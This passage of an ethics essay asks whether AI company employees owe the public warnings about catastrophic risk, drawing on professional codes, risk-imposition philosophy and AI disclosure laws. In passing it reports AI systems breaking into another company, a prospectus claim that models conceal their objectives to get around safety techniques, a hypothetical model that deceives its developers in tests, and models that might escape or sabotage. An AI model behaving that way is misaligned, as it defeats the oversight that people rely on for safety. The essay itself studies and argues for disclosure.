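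The subject is awkward for Coxon because he has questioned other people's motives. On 9 November 2026 he appeared at Stanford with the political scientist Rob Reich, in what Stanford HAI's *Upcoming Events* lists as a conversation between the two. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon blamed the lack of tight regulation partly on President Trump's advisers, naming David Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. He said they "only say things that benefit their stock price". Anyone who says this should expect questions about his own shares. A financial interest is a reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't show that the person is wrong, and this applies to Huang's reassurances as well as Coxon's warning.

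Owning shares can make a warning more believable. If the engineer says that his company's product may kill everyone, and investors take him seriously, his shares could fall by more than his house is worth. Listeners have some reason to trust a person who speaks against his own interest, so his warning may do more good than one from someone with nothing to lose. This slightly strengthens his general duty to help, unless listeners think that frightening people raises the share price.

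### What if they give the money to safety work?

Some people at AI companies donate their earnings to AI safety or plan to, and these gifts could matter a lot. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's systems at the AI company Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. The next wave of such funding depends on the AI companies listing on the stock market.

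An engineer who gives everything above an ordinary salary to safety research can reasonably deny that he is keeping the profits of a wrong. His donations may also do more good than a public statement would. But like a gift to a hospital, they don't fulfil a remedial duty to warn unless they pay for something that removes the danger or warns the people he is endangering.

Planning to give the money away doesn't remove his financial interest either. A donor who intends to sell $2 million of shares for charity wants the price to stay high, just as a colleague who plans to keep the money does. He may even find it easier to justify silence, because he can tell himself that a fall in the price would hurt safety research. He should therefore mention his shares when he speaks about the company in public.

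### Does being rich make it easier to speak?

One researcher could lose her home if she went a year without pay, while another with $5 million in the bank would barely be inconvenienced. Since the duty of easy rescue requires only small sacrifices, the richer researcher has less of an excuse for keeping quiet. Giving her money away wouldn't help her speak up, because without savings she would be more afraid of losing her job.

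But wealth only makes it easier to fulfil a duty that comes from somewhere else. A researcher who had won the lottery could afford to speak as easily as one who had made the same amount from AI. The cook could afford to speak too, but she knows no more about the risks than her neighbours do.

Wealth in shares is also less useful than money in the bank. Andrew Ho spent eight months at OpenAI and left believing that AI companies were tremendously overvalued. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he still has $700,000 of OpenAI equity. The training engineer is in a weaker position because his shares haven't vested. He could lose them by leaving, so his apparent wealth depends on staying employed by the company he would be warning people about.

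OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Vox reported in May 2024 that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and wouldn't do so if people refused to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their existing promises. The following month, Kokotajlo and twelve others published their letter asking AI companies for a right to warn.

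Before the change, a former employee who owed the public a warning could reasonably say that giving it might cost their family nearly everything it had. The duty of easy rescue doesn't demand that much, so Kokotajlo's refusal to sign went well beyond it. Former employees whom OpenAI released can no longer give that reason for keeping quiet. The change helped current employees less, because they could keep their vested shares but might lose the rest if they were dismissed.

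## Is machine learning research a profession with duties to the public?

A lifeguard has a duty to swim out to a drowning stranger because of her job. This is a *role duty*, and it ends when she leaves the job. A doctor's duties come from belonging to a profession, so she keeps them when she moves to another hospital. If machine learning research is also a profession, and its duties include warning the public, then the training engineer has a duty to warn the public however small his part in the danger.

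### How a profession creates duties

Michael Davis, who based his theory of whistleblowing on complicity, defines a profession in *Profession and Professionalism* as a number of people in the same occupation who have voluntarily organised to earn a living by "openly serving a certain moral ideal". They must serve it in a morally permissible way that goes beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality would otherwise require. Doctors, for example, organise to cure the sick, and engineers to produce and maintain safe and useful objects.

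Davis argues that the duty comes from accepting the benefits of membership in a profession. People call themselves engineers to get work, and employers trust the description because other engineers have kept to the profession's standards. Anyone who gets a job through that trust and then does less than the standards require is cheating, because they take unfair advantage of a practice they joined freely. Cheating is wrong, so every member has a moral obligation, all else equal, to follow the standards. For example, a structural engineer would be wrong to skip a safety check that the rest of the profession carries out, even if her contract doesn't mention it.

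This argument supports only the duties that a profession's standards contain. Under it, if the standards never mentioned danger, the profession's members would have no special duty to warn anyone.

An older approach identifies a profession by its licence to practise, governing body, power to discipline members, and *fiduciary duties*, which are duties to put a client's interests first. The public gives doctors privileges, such as the exclusive right to perform certain treatments, and expects protection in return. Davis thinks licences and monopolies are features of bureaucracy, and that an occupation can be a profession without them. He also denies that pay and status make an occupation a profession. Technical managers have plenty of both, but no shared ideal or code. By that reasoning, chief executives don't have a profession either, whatever their legal duties as company officers.

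### What medicine has and AI lacks

The training engineer needed no licence to start work on pretraining, and nobody can strike him off. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explained why that matters. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that these were converging on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt doubted that they would work as well as they do in medicine, because AI development lacked four things:

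1. *Common aims and fiduciary duties.* A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get well, and the doctor has to put the patient first. AI developers have no patient, and those in private companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders.
2. *A professional history.* The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847. Medicine has since revised its standards after terrible failures, including Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have had no comparable reckoning.
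3. *Proven ways to turn principles into practice.* Doctors can draw on ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies. Developers who want to be "fair" have to work out for themselves what that requires.
4. *Accountability.* A doctor can lose her licence for negligence, while a developer whose professional society expels him can carry on working.

Mittelstadt was asking whether principles would change what developers do, not whether developers have duties. People can have duties that nobody enforces, so the lack of accountability is a weak objection to a duty to warn. The lack of a fiduciary relationship is a stronger one, because it rules out the simplest basis for saying that developers owe the public what doctors owe their patients.

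The third gap is narrower for extinction than for fairness. Reasonable people disagree about what fairness is, but they agree that killing most of humanity would be harmful, even though they disagree about how likely that is.

Since 2019, disclosure laws have made more information about AI companies public. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter about slowing AI development evidently share at least one aim that isn't commercial. Older professions have also begun to adapt. The Institution of Civil Engineers, for example, overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026). But none of these changes gives engineers who train AI models a professional duty, because disclosure laws mostly bind companies, the letter set no standards for anyone's work, and ICE's code is for civil engineers.

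Some researchers think it is a mistake to rely on individual developers for safety. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger come from whole organisations, in which some people know about a hazard but deadlines, money and a culture of "no bad news" stop anyone from acting. They complain that current approaches to AI safety keep "laundering responsibility for safety to front-line developers" or to users. They also reject worries about hypothetical future AI, so they would have little sympathy for the engineer's fears.

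Their argument is a good reason not to make a safety system depend on a few people's consciences, and Mittelstadt agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on developers' personal convictions. But the argument doesn't give a developer a reason to keep quiet, because an organisation can't act on problems that nobody reports.

### Does the field meet Davis's definition?

Davis's definition is easier to satisfy because it doesn't require a licence, but it does require a shared occupation. Davis thinks chemists and chemical engineers can't form one profession because they train in different departments, learn different skills and generally do different work. People who train AI models may have studied computing, mathematics or physics, but two people tuning the same model are doing the same work wherever they studied, so this requirement isn't a serious obstacle.

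The lack of shared standards is a bigger problem. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) recalls spending the last nine minutes of a Cambridge mathematics lecture in 2015 on the power of mathematical tools and the employers who might want them. Some students wrote afterwards that they had never before heard anyone in the faculty discuss ethics seriously. If people can finish their training without hearing about professional duties, employers and the public can hardly be trusting them to follow a common set.

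Software engineers have come closer to forming a profession. In *Software Engineering Code of Ethics*, Gotterbarn, Miller and Rogerson describe how two large societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, worked together in the 1990s to set standards that employers, certifiers and universities could rely on. The resulting code applies to anyone who claims to be a software engineer or wants to become one.

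A professional society can't bind people to a code just by declaring that it applies to them. But the engineer may have joined the ACM as a student and renewed his membership ever since. If so, he has agreed to its code and has a duty to follow it, whether or not machine learning research is a profession. What that duty requires depends on the code's wording.

### Whom do the codes require members to tell?

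Four well-known codes mention danger to the public:

- In section 1.2 of its code, ACM (2018) gives computing professionals an obligation "to report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". If leaders don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The section doesn't name a recipient.
- Clause 1.04 of the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, the joint code for software engineers, requires them to tell "appropriate persons or authorities" about "any actual or potential danger" that they reasonably believe to be associated with software.
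- IEEE members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". This clause doesn't name a recipient either.
- NSPE, the American National Society of Professional Engineers, covers cases where someone overrules an engineer's judgement and endangers life or property. The engineer must then "notify their employer or client and such other authority as may be appropriate".

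None of these clauses explicitly requires anyone to address the public. The IEEE's comes closest, because the natural way to disclose a danger is to tell the people it threatens. The NSPE's is the narrowest. It would apply to the evaluator if she advised against a release and her managers went ahead, but not to the training engineer, whose judgement nobody has asked for.

The word "appropriate" is vague, and the NSPE's ethics board has had to interpret the code case by case. In a dispute about a building, the board decided that an engineer who had alerted the town supervisor should also write to the new owner, who was at risk. If nobody dealt with the problem in time, the engineer would have to go to county or state building officials.

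NSPE's *Public Health, Safety and Welfare* describes a harder case. An engineer working for an insurance company found that a structural beam in a house was inadequate, and suspected that the builders had used the same design elsewhere in the subdivision. He included this in his report to the insurer but was still uneasy, so he called the state's engineering board, which said that notifying the insurer in writing had fulfilled his professional duty. That answer might reassure the engineer, but the neighbours could go on living under an inadequate beam without knowing it.

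Professionals do not have a duty to take every concern beyond their employer. EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* summarises a 1982 case in which an engineer at a defence company reported excessive costs and delays, and his employer rejected the reports. The ethics board decided that he had a right to take the matter to the authorities but no obligation to do so, and noted that public safety was not at stake. AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have a concern that is plainly about public safety.

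A building official can close a building. If a regulator could likewise stop a dangerous model, then under the codes the evaluator would report to that regulator first. If no authority could or would act, one could argue that the public becomes an "appropriate" party, because voters can demand that someone be given the power to act. That argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond what the codes say.

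The confidentiality clauses weigh against a duty to warn the public. Section 1.7 of the ACM code allows members to disclose confidential information that is evidence of a breach of the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to appropriate authorities. The evaluator would therefore break the code if she took her test results straight to a newspaper.

Two other sections of the same code give her more support. Under section 2.5, computing professionals are in a position of trust, with "a special responsibility to provide objective, credible evaluations" to the public as well as to employers. The section calls for extraordinary care with machine learning, and a system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should be reassessed often or not used. Under section 2.7, members should share technical knowledge with the public and help people understand the consequences of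 computing. The training engineer could do this by giving an honest talk at his local library. Section 2.7 is the closest the codes come to a duty to warn the public, but it depends on what is "appropriate to the context and one's abilities", which a reluctant member could easily use as an excuse.

An earlier version of the ACM's code of ethics already obliged members to report dangers, but only those that might cause "serious personal or social damage". The ACM rarely punishes anyone for ignoring the code. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) quotes Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, as saying that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code but that "it didn't happen a lot".

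### Does reading a code change what developers do?

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut their pollution to legal levels only when it detected an official test. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) cites the case as an example of how much harm decisions about software can do. Software engineers at the company raised objections with their managers but didn't go to the authorities, and the extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States alone. The evaluator has found something uncomfortably similar in her company's model, although nobody there intended it.

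To test whether the ACM code makes a difference, researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They asked each participant to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. They told 90 participants, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 78 that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

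Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most adapted from real dilemmas that developers had posted online, and for each one chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. One scenario asked whether they would download company data to a personal drive to work at home. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code said they would, as did 6 of the 56 who hadn't. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between those who had seen the code and those who hadn't on any scenario, among students or professionals. Murphy-Hill still called it "an admirable thing" for the ACM to keep its code up to date (NC State, 2018).

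The experiment could have missed a modest effect. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71 percent of the professionals who had seen the code chose the more popular answer, compared with 59 percent of the others. With groups of about 50, a gap of that size could be real or due to chance. The comparison group had also just heard that their company cared about ethics, so the researchers were comparing a code with a general appeal to behave well. And people may answer differently when their own job is at risk.

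Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen story in one of the scenarios, and none of them was willing to write software that cheats a test. Students who didn't mention the story were significantly more likely to agree to write it. Knowing about a past case may affect people's decisions more than reading a principle, though students who follow the news may also differ in other ways.

This evidence weakens the claim that computing already has a working professional standard. Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code of ethics. On Davis's account, standards bind people once a group has accepted them in practice, and a group can hardly have accepted rules that most of its members have never heard of. ACM members may still have a duty to follow the code, since breaking a promise doesn't remove the duty to keep it.

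### Do scientists have the duty anyway?

Machine learning researchers could have a duty to warn because they are scientists, even if they don't belong to a separate profession. The climate scientists who issued the 2019 warning wrote as though all scientists had this duty. But scientists, like AI developers, don't share a single set of professional standards. Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, argues that the professional ethics of even these two neighbouring groups differ in important ways.

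Scientists everywhere do have to be honest about their results, so the evaluator shouldn't put her name to a company paper that leaves out her finding. But honesty in reporting research doesn't require raising an alarm. A chemist who never fabricates a measurement has met that standard, even if she never says publicly that her field worries her.

The argument works better for the professor. Universities give academics tenure partly so that they can say unpopular things without losing their jobs. Someone who accepts that protection and then keeps quiet about the most serious danger she knows of gives the public little in return. Perhaps this falls short of a duty, since tenure also protects her freedom to choose her subjects, but it gives her a reason to speak that a dentist doesn't have.

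### When a job title invites trust

Suppose people on a street check their stoves every night before bed. Then a warehouse owner hires a night watchman and announces that the watchman will look out for fires along the whole street, so the neighbours stop checking. If the watchman sees smoke coming from a house and says nothing, the neighbours are worse off than if the owner had never hired him. He can't excuse his silence by saying that only the warehouse owner pays him, at least if he knew what the owner had told everyone.

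Safety researchers at AI companies may be in the watchman's position. If the evaluator's company tells the public that a team of safety researchers tests every model, some people will worry less and some legislators will see less need for rules. Both are relying on her to catch dangerous behaviour and on somebody to act on it. If she knows that the company has ignored what she caught and says nothing, she lets them go on relying on a protection they don't have.

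The researcher could object that the company made this promise and she didn't. That is a good objection if the company used her job title without her knowledge, but a weaker one if she knows about the announcement and stays in the job, because her work makes the promise believable. She should first try to get the company to correct the claim. If it refuses, she has a reason to tell the public, even if she didn't cause the danger and nobody has organised her field into a profession.

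This duty covers only what a model tester's role has led people to expect of her. Nobody relies on her to forecast a catastrophe, so her role doesn't oblige her to announce that she thinks the chance of one is one in ten. People rely even less on the training engineer, since they expect him only to make the models better. A researcher whose employer presents him as an expert on catastrophic risk, and sends him to reassure journalists, has a much broader duty than either.

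### Should the field become a profession?

Mittelstadt thinks it odd that societies license doctors and lawyers but not the people who build systems to assist or replace them. He suggests first licensing developers of AI systems that are high-risk or used in the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police. Similar proposals for computing professionals had won little support by 2019. One part of Chiodo's course covers whether mathematicians need a version of the Hippocratic Oath, and its heading describes an oath as "necessary, but not sufficient".

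These may be good ideas, but a reason to create a duty doesn't show that anyone already has it. At most, people in the field may have a duty to help set up a profession. ACM recognises a similar duty for systems that become part of society's infrastructure. If suitable standards of care don't exist for them, computing professionals must ensure that somebody develops them.

Speaking up would be easier if machine learning research were a profession. A researcher who objected to a release could point to a rule that bound her colleagues too, and her managers might find it harder to treat her as a troublemaker. The IEEE Computer Society code already forbids managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. Such a rule might have some effect if a licensing body enforced it.

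But professional standards could reduce the number of public warnings. NSPE allows engineers to express technical opinions in public if they know the facts and the subject, but forbids them to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code authorises it. If AI researchers copied those rules, the evaluator would report to her managers and then to an authority, and could lose her licence for going further. To give her a duty to warn the public, the new code would have to state what she must do when her managers and the authority ignore her.

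## Do people have a right to be told about risks that AI companies impose on them?

People who live beside a chemical plant seem entitled to know what its tanks contain because they are in danger, even if nobody at the plant belongs to a profession with a duty to tell them. If the public has a similar claim against AI companies, then somebody owes the public information about the risks, regardless of what any particular researcher did, earned or promised.

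*Risk imposition* means exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Philosophers have found it hard to say when imposing a risk wrongs anyone.

### A right that would forbid driving

An absolute right not to be exposed to any risk without agreeing to it would have consequences that are hard to accept, and so would a right only against actual harm. If people had the absolute right, nobody could drive, because every trip carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and nobody could fry an egg in a block of flats. If they had a right only against actual harm, someone could put a revolver with one bullet in it to a sleeping stranger's head and pull the trigger, and the stranger would have no grounds for complaint if the gun didn't fire.

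In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, the philosopher David McCarthy (1997) argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that others may sometimes infringe it. On this view, a careful driver infringes the pedestrian's right but does nothing wrong overall, while the gunman has no such defence. We can therefore accept the right without banning cars, but we still have to work out which infringements are justified.

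In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson argues that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving can meet this test, because drivers endanger one another about equally and nearly everyone benefits from roads. Frontier AI is harder to justify this way. A few thousand people create a risk that eight billion bear, so the benefits would have to be large and reach almost everybody. People also can't judge whether the arrangement works to their advantage unless they know how big the danger is.

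John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people reduces their autonomy, even if the risk never turns into harm, because it takes away safe options. Suppose someone hides a trap on one of two paths through a wood, and you happen to take the other. You aren't hurt, but you had only one safe path when you thought you had two.

Oberdiek's account also suggests why people would have a right to know. A sign beside the trap lets you choose the other path, even though it doesn't make this one safe. Without the sign, whoever set the trap has taken away an option and also kept you from noticing the loss.

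A right to be told about risks is easier to defend than a right not to be put at risk, because telling people about an activity doesn't stop it. Drivers can keep driving while the government publishes accident figures. The right should apply only above some level of risk, or people would have to warn their neighbours every time they cooked, but a one in ten chance of killing most of humanity is well above any sensible threshold.

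Another way to permit risky activities is to make people pay for the harm they do, as drivers do through insurance. Endörfer argues that we would often lose too much by banning highly beneficial activities, and that requiring compensation is an important part of the compromise. But compensation works badly for AI disasters, even those that most people would survive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that covering a catastrophic incident may be beyond the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. People have a stronger claim to be told about a risk when they can't count on being compensated for the harm.

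### The taxi and the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström, of course, says no.

Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, who had not yet released OpenAI's GPT-5. The taxi passengers know the odds, while nobody could reliably estimate the chance that a new model would cause a catastrophe. The AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it also put eight billion lives at stake instead of four. The driver also asked his passengers, whereas Altman did not ask the people he was putting at risk.

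The driver is too easy to condemn when only five minutes are at stake. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, jumping the gap might be reasonable. Some people at AI companies think they are in that position, because AI could cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions. But the driver should still ask the passengers first, or at least warn them, because a large benefit can justify taking a risk without justifying hiding it from them.

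How much risk would be acceptable? The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested calling the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI their *Faust parameter*. He put his own at 2 percent, because he thinks humanity faces many other dangers and AI might save us from them. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried its own 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be:

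0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Humanity would then be slightly more likely to die out than to survive. The risks of successive models are probably not independent, so the 49 percent is not a literal estimate. But the public needs to know the combined risk of the whole series, and a company that describes each model as only slightly riskier than the last may never mention it.

Häggström thinks the current risk is well into double-digit percentages, and believes developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. Many experts think his estimate is far too high. The case for a right to know doesn't depend on who is correct, because people who learn that the risk is one in a billion can ignore it.

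A small group has risked everyone's life before. Before the first atomic test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that this was very unlikely, although they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead, and we now know that the atmosphere couldn't have caught fire. Wartime secrecy was a serious reason not to consult the public, and a much stronger one than a company's wish to stay ahead of its competitors.

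### Could eight billion people consent?

Doctors can't experiment on people without their informed consent. The Belmont Report, which an American commission wrote in 1979 after the Tuskegee syphilis scandal, divides consent into three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers have to tell the patient what could go wrong, make sure she understands, and leave her free to refuse.

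AI companies could tell people about the risks, and with some effort they could help many people understand them, but they can't let everyone refuse. A volunteer can leave a drug trial without ending it for the others, but nobody can individually opt out of the risks from a dangerous AI system. A right to refuse would therefore let any one of the world's eight billion people stop the project.

Häggström thinks this makes medical consent a poor model for large engineering projects. He cites a later argument by Hansson that giving everyone a veto would stop technological progress. Without a veto, individuals can't opt out, so Hansson argues that we shouldn't call the result informed consent.

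That objection rules out the veto, but the patient's claim to information can still hold. For example, someone who arrives at hospital unconscious after a car crash can't agree to take part in a trial of an emergency treatment. American rules allow such trials under strict conditions, including that the treatment might directly benefit the patients. Beforehand, the researchers must consult representatives of the local community and publicly disclose the plans, the risks and the expected benefits. The rules require more public disclosure for these trials, where nobody can give consent, than for ordinary ones.

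Häggström would replace individual consent with democratic approval. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw neither condition being met. The warnings of September 2026 made far more people aware of the danger, but they may still not know enough to judge it.

If asked, the public might not accept the risks that AI companies impose on them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

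It is also unclear whose approval counts. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election, roughly 2 percent of the people human extinction would kill. American voters can approve a power station in Ohio because most of the people it endangers live in the United States, but they have no obvious authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in Bangladesh. An international treaty would be a better form of approval, though many governments that signed it would not have asked their citizens.

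So democratic approval could be a reasonable but rough substitute for consent, though outvoted people would still bear the risk. It also requires at least as much information as individual consent does, because voters have to choose between policies for everyone, while a patient has to understand only her own treatment. People can disagree about whether individuals, national governments or the United Nations should make the final decision and still agree that whoever decides needs to know the facts.

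Information about these risks is useful even to people who can't veto them, since they can still vote or change their plans. A patient with an incurable disease has a right to know her diagnosis for much the same reason.

A company can respect people's right to be told about risks by publishing its test results where anyone can find them, without frightening those who would rather not know. This makes the right less demanding in one way than a duty to warn, because a warning has to reach people who haven't asked. Publication is enough for a modest risk that interested people can look up, but not for a grave one if the results are so technical that almost nobody understands what they mean.

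### What the law already requires companies to disclose

In 1984 a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed at least 3,700 people. The next year a sister plant in West Virginia had a leak that injured 134. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, as the EPA's *Guide to the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act* (2025) explains. (The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency.)

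Under the act, a business that keeps more than a set amount of a hazardous chemical must report it to state and local emergency planners and the fire department. For most chemicals the threshold is 10,000 pounds, so nobody has to report a bottle of bleach. The planners must give the information to anyone who asks. Many factories must also report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released, and the EPA puts the figures in a free online database. If there is a dangerous leak, the business must tell the planners immediately and advise on precautions such as evacuation. The planners have to make the reports of leaks public too, according to EPA's *What is EPCRA?*

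The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act allows secrecy only as a narrow exception. A company can leave a chemical's exact identity out of most reports if that identity is a trade secret, but it must still disclose the chemical's general class, and it can't claim trade secrecy at all when reporting a leak. Citizens can sue a business that fails to comply (Congressional Research Service, *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)*, 2012).

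The neighbours are entitled to the information because the chemicals are there, and they don't need to show that the factory has done anything wrong. Unlike Davis's theory of whistleblowing, a right to know can therefore apply to an AI company that is doing nothing wrong.

Investors have a different right: a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first tell them about the risks to their investment. Of the 335 pages in the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October 2026, 93 covered risks (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts nearly 70,000 words about risks in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with under 16,000 in Meta's.

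Anthropic's prospectus reports concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It attributes these concerns to people inside the company as well as to outside researchers and regulators. The prospectus also warns that the models' abilities may improve faster than the company can develop safety measures, and that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

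Anyone can read this information, but the company owes it to people who may buy shares, because the law is protecting their money. Ortutay quotes a market strategist who praises the rules because they help people decide whether to take part. Investors can therefore give something close to informed consent, since they receive a description of the risks and can buy something else if they don't like it. Someone who never buys a share can read the same pages but can't decline the risk. A private company that raised all its money from a few rich funds wouldn't have to publish a prospectus.

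A company can also satisfy investors without saying plainly what it believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the prospectus understates the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence on existential risks begins with "Concerns have been raised" and doesn't estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, according to Nolan. That estimate matters much more to the public than to investors, who may not need it because their shares would be worthless after such a catastrophe, whatever they paid for them.

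Three American states have passed laws on disclosing the dangers of frontier AI specifically: California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises. Their strictest rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

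| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| What everyone can read | A safety framework, and a report on each new model that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly independent audit |
| What goes to state officials | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | Incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries | Incidents within 72 hours, and the same summaries |
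| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These laws give the public less than the 1986 act gives neighbours of a chemical plant, who can read the report of a particular leak. In California and New York, reports of AI incidents are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only yearly reports that combine the incidents and leave out names. Ordinary citizens can't sue under the RAISE Act or the Illinois law, and only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

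The California Legislature justifies the secrecy by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a security hole until someone fixes it, but a poor one for waiting up to a year to tell people that a company lost control of a model and somebody got hurt, without naming the company even then.

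The evaluator's test results show how much the laws leave out. Her company hasn't released the model yet, so it doesn't have to publish a report on it. Her finding probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident either, because SB 53 covers models that deceive their developers, but not when the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. If the company releases the model, it will have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, and leaving out her result might break the law's ban on materially misleading statements. But if the company uses the model only for its own research, it will send the summary to state officials in confidence, and the public may never see it.

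The public has a moral claim to be told about a model's risks even before the company sells it, because a model that might escape or sabotage the company's work puts people at risk as soon as it exists. Similarly, a chemical company has to report the hazardous chemicals it stores, even if it hasn't sold them yet.

### When does the duty pass to an employee?

If the public has a right to know about these risks, the duty to inform it falls first on the company, which creates the danger and knows most about it. Governments come next, since they allow the work to continue and receive confidential reports about it. The evaluator is neither, so it isn't obvious that the public has a right to hear from her.

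A hospital patient has a right to know what her scan shows. A radiographer who spots a tumour shouldn't normally phone her, because a doctor will see her that afternoon and can explain it better. But suppose the radiographer learns that the hospital has hidden the result because it would expose an earlier mistake. The radiographer can then no longer leave it to the doctor, and has to make sure that somebody tells the patient.

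An employer's duties don't generally pass to its staff, so a company's failure to meet its duties isn't enough by itself to give an employee a duty. If a company won't pay its suppliers, its accountant doesn't have to pay them out of her own savings. But she shouldn't send them a letter saying that the money is on its way, and if one of them is about to lose his house because he believes it is, she has a strong reason to tell him the truth.

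The evaluator likewise needs her own reason to speak, and she has one because few other people have her information and lives may depend on it. The right to know also weakens the company's demand that she keep quiet, because her confidentiality agreement can't cancel the company's duty to inform the public. Having the radiographer sign such an agreement wouldn't entitle the hospital to hide the tumour from the patient either.

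So the duty passes to her when the company is withholding something important that it owes the public, she knows this, and nobody with more authority is going to disclose it. Breaking a disclosure law is the clearest sign of withholding, but obeying the law doesn't prove that the company is disclosing everything it owes, since SB 53 doesn't cover results like hers. Delay alone isn't a sign of withholding, because a company can responsibly take three weeks to check a surprising result or fix a weakness that criminals could exploit. But it is not behaving responsibly if it says it is still checking on the day of release.

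She should still try her superiors first and officials next. SB 53 protects staff in jobs like hers who report serious dangers to either, though its new protections don't cover telling the press.

SB 53 lets California fine a company that fails to publish or report what the law requires, but it doesn't let the state stop a dangerous release. An official who receives the evaluator's result can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. If they all file it without acting, the officials are also withholding it from the public, and the evaluator is in the same position as before she reported it.

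A right to be told about risks gives the training engineer much less reason to speak. He has no test results that the company is hiding, and though the public may be entitled to know how dangerous the company thinks its models are, that doesn't extend to every employee's private opinion. He would have something to correct only if the company misrepresented what its staff believe, for example by telling a legislator that nobody who works on its models is worried.

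## How much can be asked of an ordinary researcher?

What an ordinary researcher owes the public depends partly on what speaking would cost. People might ask five things of a researcher who fears a catastrophe, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. not misleading anyone about the danger;
2. answering candidly when someone asks;
3. signing a joint statement;
4. speaking alone, under their own name;
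5. resigning in order to speak.

Which actions demand the most of a researcher can vary with circumstances. A candid answer on live television may cause more trouble than a blog post that few people read, and a researcher who was about to leave gives up little by resigning.

### Honesty is cheap

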